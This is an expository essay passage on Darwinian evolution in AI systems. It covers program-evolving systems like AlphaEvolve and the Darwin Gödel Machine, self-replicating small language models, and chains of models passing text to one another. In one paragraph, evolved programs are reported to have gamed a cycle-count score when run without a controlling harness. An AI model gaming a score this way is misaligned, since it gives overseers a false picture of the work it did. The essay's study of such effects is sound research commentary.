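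AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the 49 that Strassen's method requires. It produced the search program behind its matrix results from a simple starting program through a series of 15 mutations. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also sped up an important piece of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes, so the evolved code slightly reduced the time needed to train the models that generate its mutations.

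Later users have let programs inherit more than their parent's code. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), which concerns how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size, used AlphaEvolve to modify a program that took about five hours to run. Each new version started from the best solution its parent had found, and results improved when the search passed on that solution together with the code.

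In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the evolving program modifies its own code. The process starts with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, software picks a parent from an archive, a separate model reads the parent's failures and suggests one improvement, and the parent writes this into its own code. The new agent goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language models inside the agents never change. Useful changes included a more precise tool for editing files and making several attempts and choosing the best.

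Software picks parents with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. After nine working offspring, the better agent's weight has fallen to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. The rule therefore favours success but keeps one successful line from taking over.

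### Do the gains build on stored ancestors?

Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. The best scores on samples of the two benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
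| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |

The version that keeps only the latest working agent has one individual at a time, each an exact copy of the last apart from the new change. It achieved almost nothing in 80 rounds. Faithful copying was not enough without a choice among variants. The archive provides that choice and also removes the danger of the error threshold. In Eigen's model, the best sequence disappears if it doesn't keep replacing itself. In the full system, about half of all new agents had lost the ability to edit code, but a bad mutation wasted only one round because the parent was still in the archive.

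Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A search that always branches from the best agent would have abandoned both lines, which may explain its lower score. The gap between the full system and the version with a fixed modifier suggests that agents also became better at producing good offspring. I would not rely on the smaller differences, such as 39.7 against 39.0, because a score near 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, which discourages repeats.

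The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of clades, meaning an agent together with its descendants. An agent that scores poorly can still count as a good parent if its descendants are strong.

Novikov and colleagues compared the full AlphaEvolve system with a version that gave the model the same initial program every time, so that nothing could accumulate. Averaged over three runs, the full system did clearly better on both matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a similar test of an open-source system of the same kind. On one problem, packing 32 circles into a square, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result.

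These comparisons show that building on earlier programs helps, but a model that sees earlier programs might improve them without any selection by score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) separates the effects of inheritance and selection using two baselines. The first asks a model for a program from scratch many times and keeps the best at the end, so nothing is inherited. In the second, each generation builds on a random subset of the earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. The paper compares both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem.

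The first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. In ten machine-learning competitions, the second baseline matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in six and the first in only two, which suggests that inheritance helped there even without selection along the way. The exception that most favours long accumulation is a sphere-packing problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, both baselines 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

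*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how well the simple baselines perform. It notes that they do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the domains tested, and finds them worse in the three domains it examines. Its own method is also simple, but it repeatedly changes a stored program while the model stays fixed, and it competes with the larger systems. The dispute is therefore mostly about how elaborate the selection has to be. Cumulative selection over programs works, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gives the most direct evidence for it, but an intelligent source of mutations provides much of the improvement that selection provides in biology.

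### People write the scoring rule

In all of these systems, people decide what counts as success, so the process is closer to breeding pigeons than to natural selection. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, a programmer provides the instructions, the first program and the evaluator. Google's commercial version supplies the models, the database and the software that builds prompts, but according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the evaluator's design depends on each customer's purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents but not its benchmark, its archive or its rule for choosing parents.

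How people formulate a problem can matter more than the search. On a problem about an uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs searched a wider class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

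A scoring rule can also reward luck. When Gideoni and colleagues had search systems design agents for a mathematics competition, the winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on fresh questions than on the ones used for selection. Part of the drop probably came from the fresh questions being harder, but the winners also scored lower when the team retested them on the original questions. The systems had partly selected for luck, which offspring do not inherit even when software copies the code exactly.

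Programs can also raise a score without doing what the score's designers wanted. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports a task in which a system had to make a piece of code run in fewer processor cycles. The full system cut the count to 1,138 without gaming the score. Without the software harness that controls the evolution, one of three runs reached 1,167 legitimately, and the other two gamed the score.

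## Experiments with language models that reproduce

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve lineages of programs, whereas Hintze made the language model itself reproduce. He wanted to know whether such models could be alive in the Darwinian sense, meaning able to evolve by natural selection. Most of his models have only about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, small enough to train new ones from scratch in every generation.

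He tried three ways of reproducing.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A text, from which a new model is trained | Random errors when the parent writes out the text |
| Copying the weights with changes | The weights | Random changes that a program written by the parent makes to the weights |
| Teaching | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Random errors in what the parent writes |

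### Retraining from an inherited text

The inherited text, which Hintze calls a genome, is both a program that trains a new model and the text that the new model learns to write out. A new model doesn't inherit its parent's weights, so this way of reproducing comes close to the standard that Gabora took from von Neumann and Holland. But the text isn't fully sequestered, because the parent's trained weights produce each copy, and a model that has learned the text badly also copies it badly.

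Hintze's software environment runs the programs, supplies the computing power and draws each character of the new text at random from the model's probabilities. It sometimes draws an unlikely character, which is how mutations arise. The environment applies the same rules to every model and never inspects a text.

Hintze first followed a single line of descent for three generations. The ancestor's text was 1,791 characters long, and in each generation he had the model write 20 copies. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact. If errors occur independently at each character, the model miscopied about one character in 5,400, nearly two million times the error rate of cells copying DNA.

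None of the inexact copies worked, because nearly the whole text was program code and almost any change broke it. To test whether offspring inherit mutations, Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which the models copy but the computer never runs. In one working offspring, "evs." replaced the word "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same mistake, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. Unlike the student in the lecture, these models start from random weights and have learned no English beyond the text they inherit, so they copy a misspelling as readily as anything else.

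### Selection for accurate copying

This ancestor copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze designed another that made exact copies only about 5.5 per cent of the time. He also chose its settings so that a small error in the text would usually alter the model slightly instead of breaking it.

He started a population of 100 from this ancestor and gave each member 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. A member used some of these for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, at one trillion operations each. The environment then pooled all the offspring, including any that would fail, and drew 100 at random. Nobody scored the models, but those that used fewer operations for training left more offspring, and those that copied accurately left more working ones.

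The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion operations for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. At an exact-copy rate of 5.5 per cent, a parent would make about 1.3 exact copies, just above the one that a lineage needs to persist if most inexact copies fail. For a text of 2,750 characters, that rate implies about one error per 950 characters. By the error threshold formula, a parent with 24 offspring could then maintain a text of at most about 3,000 characters, slightly more than the actual length. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked.

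Two mutations then took over the population. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. The first made the network slightly wider, and the second made it learn faster. Hintze counted the offspring of the models in which the mutations arose.

| Generation | Model | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ancestor | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | First mutation | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | Both mutations | 25 | 21 |

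By generation 16, 92 per cent of copies were exact, and all 88 working models descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations. At that accuracy, a parent with 25 offspring could maintain a text of roughly 100,000 characters.

The family tree fits selection much better than attraction. If receivers had been transforming the text in similar ways, the same changes would have appeared in many separate lines. Instead, each change spread by descent, and its carriers left many more exact copies than their rivals. Chance may have helped the changes spread, since few models worked when the mutations arose, and Hintze reports only one population of this kind. The second improvement built on the first, so this is a case of cumulative selection, though a very short one.

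In an earlier experiment with the same ancestor, he chose parents in proportion to how fast they reproduced, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant with destroyed settings hardly trained at all, so it reproduced quickly and took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### Content that selection ignored

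Hintze followed single lines of descent for up to 300 steps. At each step, software tested several offspring, kept the best one and discarded the parent, even if every offspring scored lower. In two of the lines, the score depended on how accurately and efficiently the offspring copied, not on the other content in the inherited text.

In one of these lineages, the text contained 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and the first model could answer questions about all of them. After 300 steps, errors had changed 26 of the 100 lines of text. This corresponds to a copying accuracy of about 99.9 per cent per line per step, so even very accurate copying changes about a quarter of the lines over 300 steps if nothing removes the errors. The loss also depends on whether it is measured by exact wording or by correct answers, since the model could still answer 84 of the questions.

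In the other line, the text contained an abridged short story. Words lost letters, the meaning moved steadily away from the original, and the story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Hintze attributes the changes to drift, but selection probably favoured the deletions, because a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy and the score rewarded using fewer. Over the whole line, the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

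In the third line, a simulated agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and 64 letters in the inherited text determined how it moved. Here the score depended only on the task. The ancestor handled 47.5 per cent of the trials correctly. Within 8 steps the line passed 77.5 per cent, the best possible result for an agent without memory, and at step 107 it had a perfect score.

Such fast progress required a lot of variation in the 64 letters. Hintze had the models make about four changes to them per offspring and copy everything else accurately. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to the parent outside those letters. He compares this to disease-causing bacteria in which a few stretches of DNA mutate much faster than the rest.

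But with that much variation, only about 2 per cent of offspring inherit all 64 letters unchanged, or fewer than one in a batch of 20 on average. A perfect set of letters would probably be lost at the next step unless many of the possible changes were harmless. Hintze reports the line only up to the step at which it became perfect, so the experiment shows that a line of language models can find a good solution but not whether it can keep one.

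The language model did not make the search faster, either. The line of language models reached 94 per cent after 55 steps. When Hintze had an ordinary program mutate the letters instead, 30 simulated lines reached 95 per cent after about 65 steps.

Meanwhile, parts of the copying machinery that did not affect the score got worse. At step 2, an error roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, another error left the code that varied the letters unable to produce three of the twelve in use.

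### Weights that change as they are copied

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. The parent writes a program that copies its weights and changes a few at random. The offspring inherits the weights but writes its own program. An error in the program can prevent the parent from reproducing or affect how it builds its offspring, but the offspring does not inherit the error.

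Each model had 10,761 weights and was scored on the same block task. Each additional correct trial out of 80 multiplied a model's expected number of offspring by 1.2. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At every rate, the working models improved on the ancestor's score of 50 per cent but averaged only 57 to 60 per cent, and no population came close to a perfect score.

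At the highest rate, each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so about one weight changed per copy. Most of these populations died out because mutations that broke the program accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

The threshold formula helps explain why improvement was so hard. An advantage of 1.2 can preserve an exact set of weights only if at least 83 per cent of copies are unchanged. The expected shares of unchanged copies, from the highest mutation rate to the lowest, are about 34, 72, 90 and 97 per cent. Many changes to weights are harmless, so the two higher rates may have been less destructive than these figures suggest. The two lower rates met the threshold, but at the lowest one a whole population produced only about three changed weights per generation. Any mutation that had an effect was also more likely to damage the copying program than to improve the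 agent, since the program made up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters that each model wrote.

Twelve of the populations at the highest rate survived in an unexpected way, by ceasing to mutate. Nearly every working model in them had the same two-character error in the program it wrote, which disabled the instruction to change the weights. For 20 generations, every offspring had exactly the same weights as its parent. The error arose separately in each population, but all the populations came from one ancestor, whose weights may have made this error likely. If so, a bias in copying helped to produce the error and selection then spread it.

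Such an error helps a lineage immediately. If mutations cause a fifth of a mutating model's offspring to fail, a model that never mutates leaves 1.25 times as many working offspring. This is a larger advantage than an extra correct trial gives, and it requires no search. The error harms the lineage later, when there are no new variants from which to improve.

Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a score of zero to every offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations he tested under this rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, about 97 per cent of offspring would score zero, so extinction at that rate is hardly surprising.

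Biologists had seen the same conflict in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time and memory. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, found that populations adapted best over the long run with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate itself could evolve, it fell far below that. In 50 contests, programs that never mutated beat otherwise identical programs with the best rate every time, in fewer than 40 generations. Rates did evolve close to the optimum in simplified settings where a population could improve without first getting much worse. Hintze's result adds that a lineage can discover how to turn off mutation by itself.

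Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. These were not language models. Each network learned to copy a 100-bit description of its own design and to recognise handwritten digits, and those that recognised digits better had more offspring. Mutations came from copying errors, and the average number per copy fell 175-fold, to 0.04.

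One probable reason is that copying and digit recognition use the same network, so improving one can harm the other. In one case, a mutation raised digit accuracy from 93 to 96 per cent but also raised the copying error rate from under 0.02 to 5.5 mutations per copy, and only about 6 per cent of the offspring survived. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, found a similar trade-off in networks that learn to output their own weights. Hintze's frozen populations could copy perfectly without this trade-off.

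### Teaching a larger model

No inherited text of reasonable length could hold all the knowledge in a useful language model. A parent can instead generate text for its child to train on. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small downloadable model with 0.6 billion weights that its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. He fine-tuned it to write out an inherited text and then had it train a child that started from random weights.

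The child copied the inherited text almost perfectly. After it had trained on about a billion tokens of its parent's output, most of the copies it wrote worked and many were exact. One text written by a less trained child was also used successfully to train a grandchild.

The parent's knowledge came through much less well. Hintze measured how much of the parent's advantage over guessing the child recovered on seven benchmarks. After training on 2 billion tokens of its parent's output, the child had recovered about a third. For example, if chance is 25 per cent on a test and the parent scores 75, a child that recovers a third of the advantage scores about 42. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.41 of the advantage, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it is unclear whether there is a ceiling.

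The child agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's own output, and it kept more of the facts the parent was most confident about. Hintze expects further losses with each generation, as in model collapse, but he measured only one generation.

The two results show how much fidelity can vary within a single act of reproduction. The inherited text was short, and the child saw its exact wording repeatedly during training. The child learned everything else only from a sample of the parent's writing. A mutation in the inherited text could therefore be passed on reliably, while an improvement in the parent's general ability would probably reach its offspring in weakened form. Hintze had only one parent, so he did not test whether differences between parents would reappear in their children, and the recovery figure measures fidelity rather than heritability.

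Computing time is the other obstacle. Generating the text and training a child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. With 10 billion tokens per child, a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

### Designed ancestors and earlier digital organisms

Hintze's experiments make a good case that tiny language models can evolve by Darwinian selection. The retrained models meet all three conditions and pass on variation that arises from their own copying errors. Shvartzman and Ram's networks, which are built quite differently, support the same conclusion. How much further the conclusion extends depends on what Hintze supplied.

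Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestors under his supervision; he did not look for a replicator that arose by itself. When he asked models for a self-replicating text, five of nine leading models and two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights produced one that worked for at least two generations. None of the eighteen models he ran on local machines succeeded.

Designed ancestors are not unusual in this field. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray seeded a virtual computer called Tierra with a self-copying program he had written. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the program's descendants diversified into forms that included parasites. Later work shows that a designed ancestor isn't always necessary. In *Computational Life* (2024), self-replicating programs tended to arise from random programs that interacted and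 modified each other, without any explicit measure of success. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs and found that self-replication and the ability to evaluate polynomials evolved together.

A designed ancestor is not necessarily a good one either. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) generated three billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could reproduce. About 3 per cent of these hardly improved over 1,000 generations, so a program that can reproduce cannot always evolve well. But when the researchers rewarded logical operations, all 58 random replicators of one length evolved at least one operation in at least one run, while the standard hand-written program of that length did so in only one run out of ten. Hintze's ancestors could likewise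 be more or less able to evolve than typical replicators.

His models also depend on an environment that trains them and samples their text. He points out that viruses depend on their hosts in much the same way, which seems a fair answer, because Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not require an organism to be self-sufficient. A more serious limitation is that the environment's rules shaped the results. Descendants of the same poor ancestor became accurate copiers under one rule for choosing parents and died out under another. In the single lines of descent, software picked the winner at each step, as a breeder would. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, avoided explicit scoring by letting new programs overwrite old ones in a limited space. His programs, which train networks to write out the programs' own code, came to reproduce about four times as fast, although code he had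 written supplied the mutations.

Hintze's population also evolved only modestly compared with the older systems. It ran for 16 generations, and the two mutations that spread did so by disabling settings. In Tierra, descendants came to exploit one another. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes research in which complex functions evolved in Avida through many intermediate steps. Nothing comparable has appeared in language models that reproduce, perhaps because each generation takes so much computing.

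The results apply least to large models. The smallest model that wrote a working self-replicating text had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one Hintze had the resources to copy by teaching. He sees one remaining route for a capable model, which is to fine-tune an exact copy on training text that is itself inherited and varied. This route is untested, and he would call it Lamarckian rather than Darwinian, though that label does not rule out selection.

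## Experiments that pass text from model to model

Hintze's small models inherited text by training on it. When models only read each other's text in their prompts, researchers study what is passed on using transmission chains, in which each model receives the previous one's output, as in the game of telephone.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain method in *Remembering* (1932) to study how memories and stories change when people reproduce them repeatedly. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), later researchers also used chains as small models of cultural evolution and found, for example, that musical structure emerges through oral transmission.

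In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield appear to have been the first to pass text along a chain built from a language model. According to Vallinder and Hughes, the model favoured the same kinds of content as people do, such as social and negative information. One would expect this of a model trained on human writing.

### Measuring the pull

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured how texts change as they pass from model to model. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and 20 texts written by people. The instruction was to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps with one model and one instruction. They ran five chains for every combination of model, text and instruction, 1,800 in all. Software scored the texts for toxicity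 (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length in characters.

To locate attractors, the team fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If s lies between −1 and 1, running one 50-step chain after another brings every text closer to I / (1 − s), the value that the formula leaves unchanged. This value is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. Suppose that, for text length, I is 600 characters and s is 0.25. After one chain, a text of 2,000 characters ends at 1,100 and a text of 400 ends at 700. The attractor's position is 800 characters and its strength is 0.75.

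The slope s is the heritability formula applied to 50 steps at once, with the first text as parent and the last as offspring. Strength is therefore the share of the original differences between texts that disappears over a chain. Each text has exactly one successor, so selection among texts cannot cause this loss.

By this definition, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest, and its scores soon gathered near zero. Continuing a text produced stronger attraction than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. A model told to continue a text isn't told to copy it, so we should expect little of the original to remain after 50 steps. But when the team varied only how much freedom an instruction allowed, more freedom again meant stronger attraction. The same model can thus sit at different points on Acerbi and Mesoudi's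 scale from preservation to reconstruction, depending on its prompt.

Small changes at each step can add up to an effect that isn't visible after one step. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. The attractor's position also depends on the model's weights. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Fine-tuned versions of two models had attractors at shorter, more difficult texts than their base models did.

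A straight line can represent only one attractor, which is a weakness of the method. With both Llama 3 models, positivity scores gathered around two values, much as beliefs do in the moon model. The estimated position may then fall between the two, where few texts end up.

### Translation and relayed news

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a court fined a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion. The amount was still 50,000, but pounds had become dollars and the car's value had become compensation.

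To measure such losses, the team had another model judge what share of a text's claims the original supported. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 processed news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less Thai in training. In a chain that mixed two models and passed through four languages each round, the original supported only about 5 per cent of the claims after ten rounds.

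Stricter instructions to the translator and a lower temperature each preserved more of the facts. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at 1 it kept falling. Near zero there is so little randomness that a text that comes back from translation unchanged stays unchanged in later rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a related finding by Wang and colleagues, in which repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle between two versions.

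Mohamed and colleagues compared each text only with its own original. Random errors and attraction toward a common form would both move a text further from its original, so their design can measure fidelity but cannot distinguish attraction from drift.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested whether texts change in a shared direction. They ran 100-step chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking it at each step to share the important parts of a message with the next agent. The ten starting texts presented the same facts about artificial sweeteners in tones from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, the tentative texts had become firmer and the assertive ones milder, and all scored about 4.4. The variance between them had fallen by 98.5 per cent.

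The texts converged from both sides without any selection among them, which is strong evidence of attraction, at least for this model and instruction. The gap between the more tentative and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so a trace of the starting points remained. If the gap shrank at a constant rate, each step preserved about 97.5 per cent of it, and a researcher who looked at only one step would have concluded that the model copies tone almost perfectly.

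Ghafouri and Ferrara also started 100 chains from the same text, so selection among texts had no variation to act on. The text attributed three views on data privacy to the people who hold them. By the end, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and the texts tended to present the issue as an analytical framework instead of a disagreement. Directed change in a population with only one variant is another sign of attraction.

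A third test tracked 26 facts from a news article through chains of 100 steps. On average, 8.8 facts survived to the end, and most of the others disappeared within the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Half the hedges were lost after one step. The article shrank from 195 words to about 50.

If the units are facts rather than texts, this counts as selection, as with the stories that people passed along a chain. But this kind of selection only removes facts, so it cannot build up an improvement.

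People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. If readers prefer to share such texts, selection could favour the same form that attraction already produces.

### Reading a model's expectations from a chain

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to estimate a language model's prior. They relied on the theorem that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior if each one samples its hypothesis from its posterior. In one task, GPT-4 received the age of a random man and predicted how long he would live. Software then drew a random age between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 predicted a lifespan from the new age. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task.

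The final distributions looked much like those from chains of people, but that comparison is only visual. In a task about causes and effects, the team ran a stricter test by using the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, against 0.85 for a prior that treats every value as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the figures were 0.79 and 0.72. The recovered prior appears to capture something about how GPT-4 judges single cases, but not much more than the equal-likelihood prior does.

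The coin task is harder to interpret. At each step, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and software used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The estimates clustered near 0 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths interpreted as GPT-4's prior.

Drift could produce the same pattern. Suppose a learner reports the proportion of heads it has seen. Once a batch contains no heads, the learner reports zero, and every later batch contains no heads either. Starting from a fair coin, about six in ten such chains would get stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 steps. In Bayesian terms, this learner has a prior concentrated at the two extremes, so the theorem still holds. But we cannot tell from the chain whether a model expects trick coins or faithfully copies the proportion it sees.

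Interpreting the end point as a prior also requires the model to sample its responses. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses the same kind of task and proposes a way to distinguish models that decide at random from those that decide deterministically. Perez and colleagues avoid the problem by treating an attractor only as a fixed point of the chain, without assuming that language models have priors as people do.

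### Models in conversation

The best-known attractor in language models appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected the copies with almost no instructions and described the results in the system card for its Claude 4 models (2025), a public report on the models' behaviour and risks. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Within 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or nearly empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

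These open conversations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all started from similar points. The system card's other results are more informative. In automated safety tests that gave Claude specific tasks or roles, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. But the state depended on the set-up. When the copies could end a conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual content appeared.

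A conversation also differs from a transmission chain in that both speakers can see everything said so far, so an early remark can directly influence every later turn. According to one explanation that Ko and Geiping mention, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, and the effect compounds.

Ko and Geiping tested for attractors more systematically, with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the topic's average, which removes most of the subject matter. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started in a region common to all models and then moved to one typical of that model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did conversations in which neither copy had to take a side.

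To check that the regions were distinct, the team divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. A ratio above 1 means the nearest other model lies further away than the model's own variation. Every model's ratio exceeded 1, ranging from 1.5 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

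When two different models debated, each moved toward its partner's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew others toward its style, such as its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily toward its partners' styles. In a mixed population, a style could therefore spread because some models convert their partners, even if nobody prefers it. In an evolutionary causal matrix, this would appear in the off-diagonal entries, which represent conversion from other types.

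The "spiritual bliss" state also occurs in models other than Claude. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reach it in the first half of a conversation and stay there. But the state does not persist in every Claude model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card, lists the most common topic as consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46 per cent). *Section 7* of the same summary lists it as uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (50 per cent). A company can thus change an attractor from one model to the next, intentionally or not.

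### Notes that improve without selection

Most of these chains lose information because their only source is the starting text. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built chains that could also gain information, using 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one world in turn, each for a single life, and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length written by a world's designer could state all the rules, and every model given one scored at least 4.6 out of 5.

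The notes did improve. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 points with no note and 3.77 in the last four lives of a chain. But a single agent that played eight lives with full memory scored 4.41 in its last four. For most models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life.

Liu also checked the notes fact by fact. If a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did 89 per cent of the time. If a fact was missing, the next note included it 14 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as in the summaries example, the share of correct facts would settle at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56 per cent. The actual share rose from 30 per cent after the first life to 50 per cent by the fifth and then stayed there. A balance between forgetting and rediscovery is therefore enough to explain the plateau.

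Nobody chose among the notes, so the improvement came from what the agents learned in play, which Boyd and Richerson would call guided variation. Liu's figures allow a rough estimate of what selection could have added. A typical world had six facts, so if notes lose facts independently, a complete note produces a complete successor only about half the time (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5). By Eigen's formula, selection could then maintain complete notes only if they had at least twice as many readers as competing notes, unless agents often rediscovered the missing facts.

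The losses came mostly from summarising summaries. Letting the agent writing a note also read the full record of earlier lives recovered 70 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss on the ten worlds where that loss was largest. Asking the agent to revise the old note, or to write a structured ledger, helped little.

### A population in which half survive

An experiment can detect selection only if something in it can leave more copies than its rivals.

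| Design | Who or what leaves more copies? | Starting points | What the design can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a text 50 times | Nothing; one successor each | 20 different texts | Attraction, from convergence |
| Translating back and forth | Nothing | 450 documents, each compared only with itself | Loss, but not its direction |
| Relaying a message | No text, but some facts last longer | Ten tones in one test, a single text in others | Attraction among texts, selection among facts |
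| Repeated estimates | Nothing | Several starting values in some tasks | Attraction, which can resemble drift |
| Self-conversation | Nothing | 20 topics in the debates | Attraction |
| Handing over notes | Nothing | No note at first | Improvement without selection |
| Donor Game | The better-scoring half of the agents | Five first generations per model | Change, but not how much is due to selection |

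In the older experiment, the Donor Game (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents running on the same model each started with ten units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give away some of their units, and the recipients got twice the amount. The group grows richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own units and receiving others'. Donors could see how their recipient had recently treated others.

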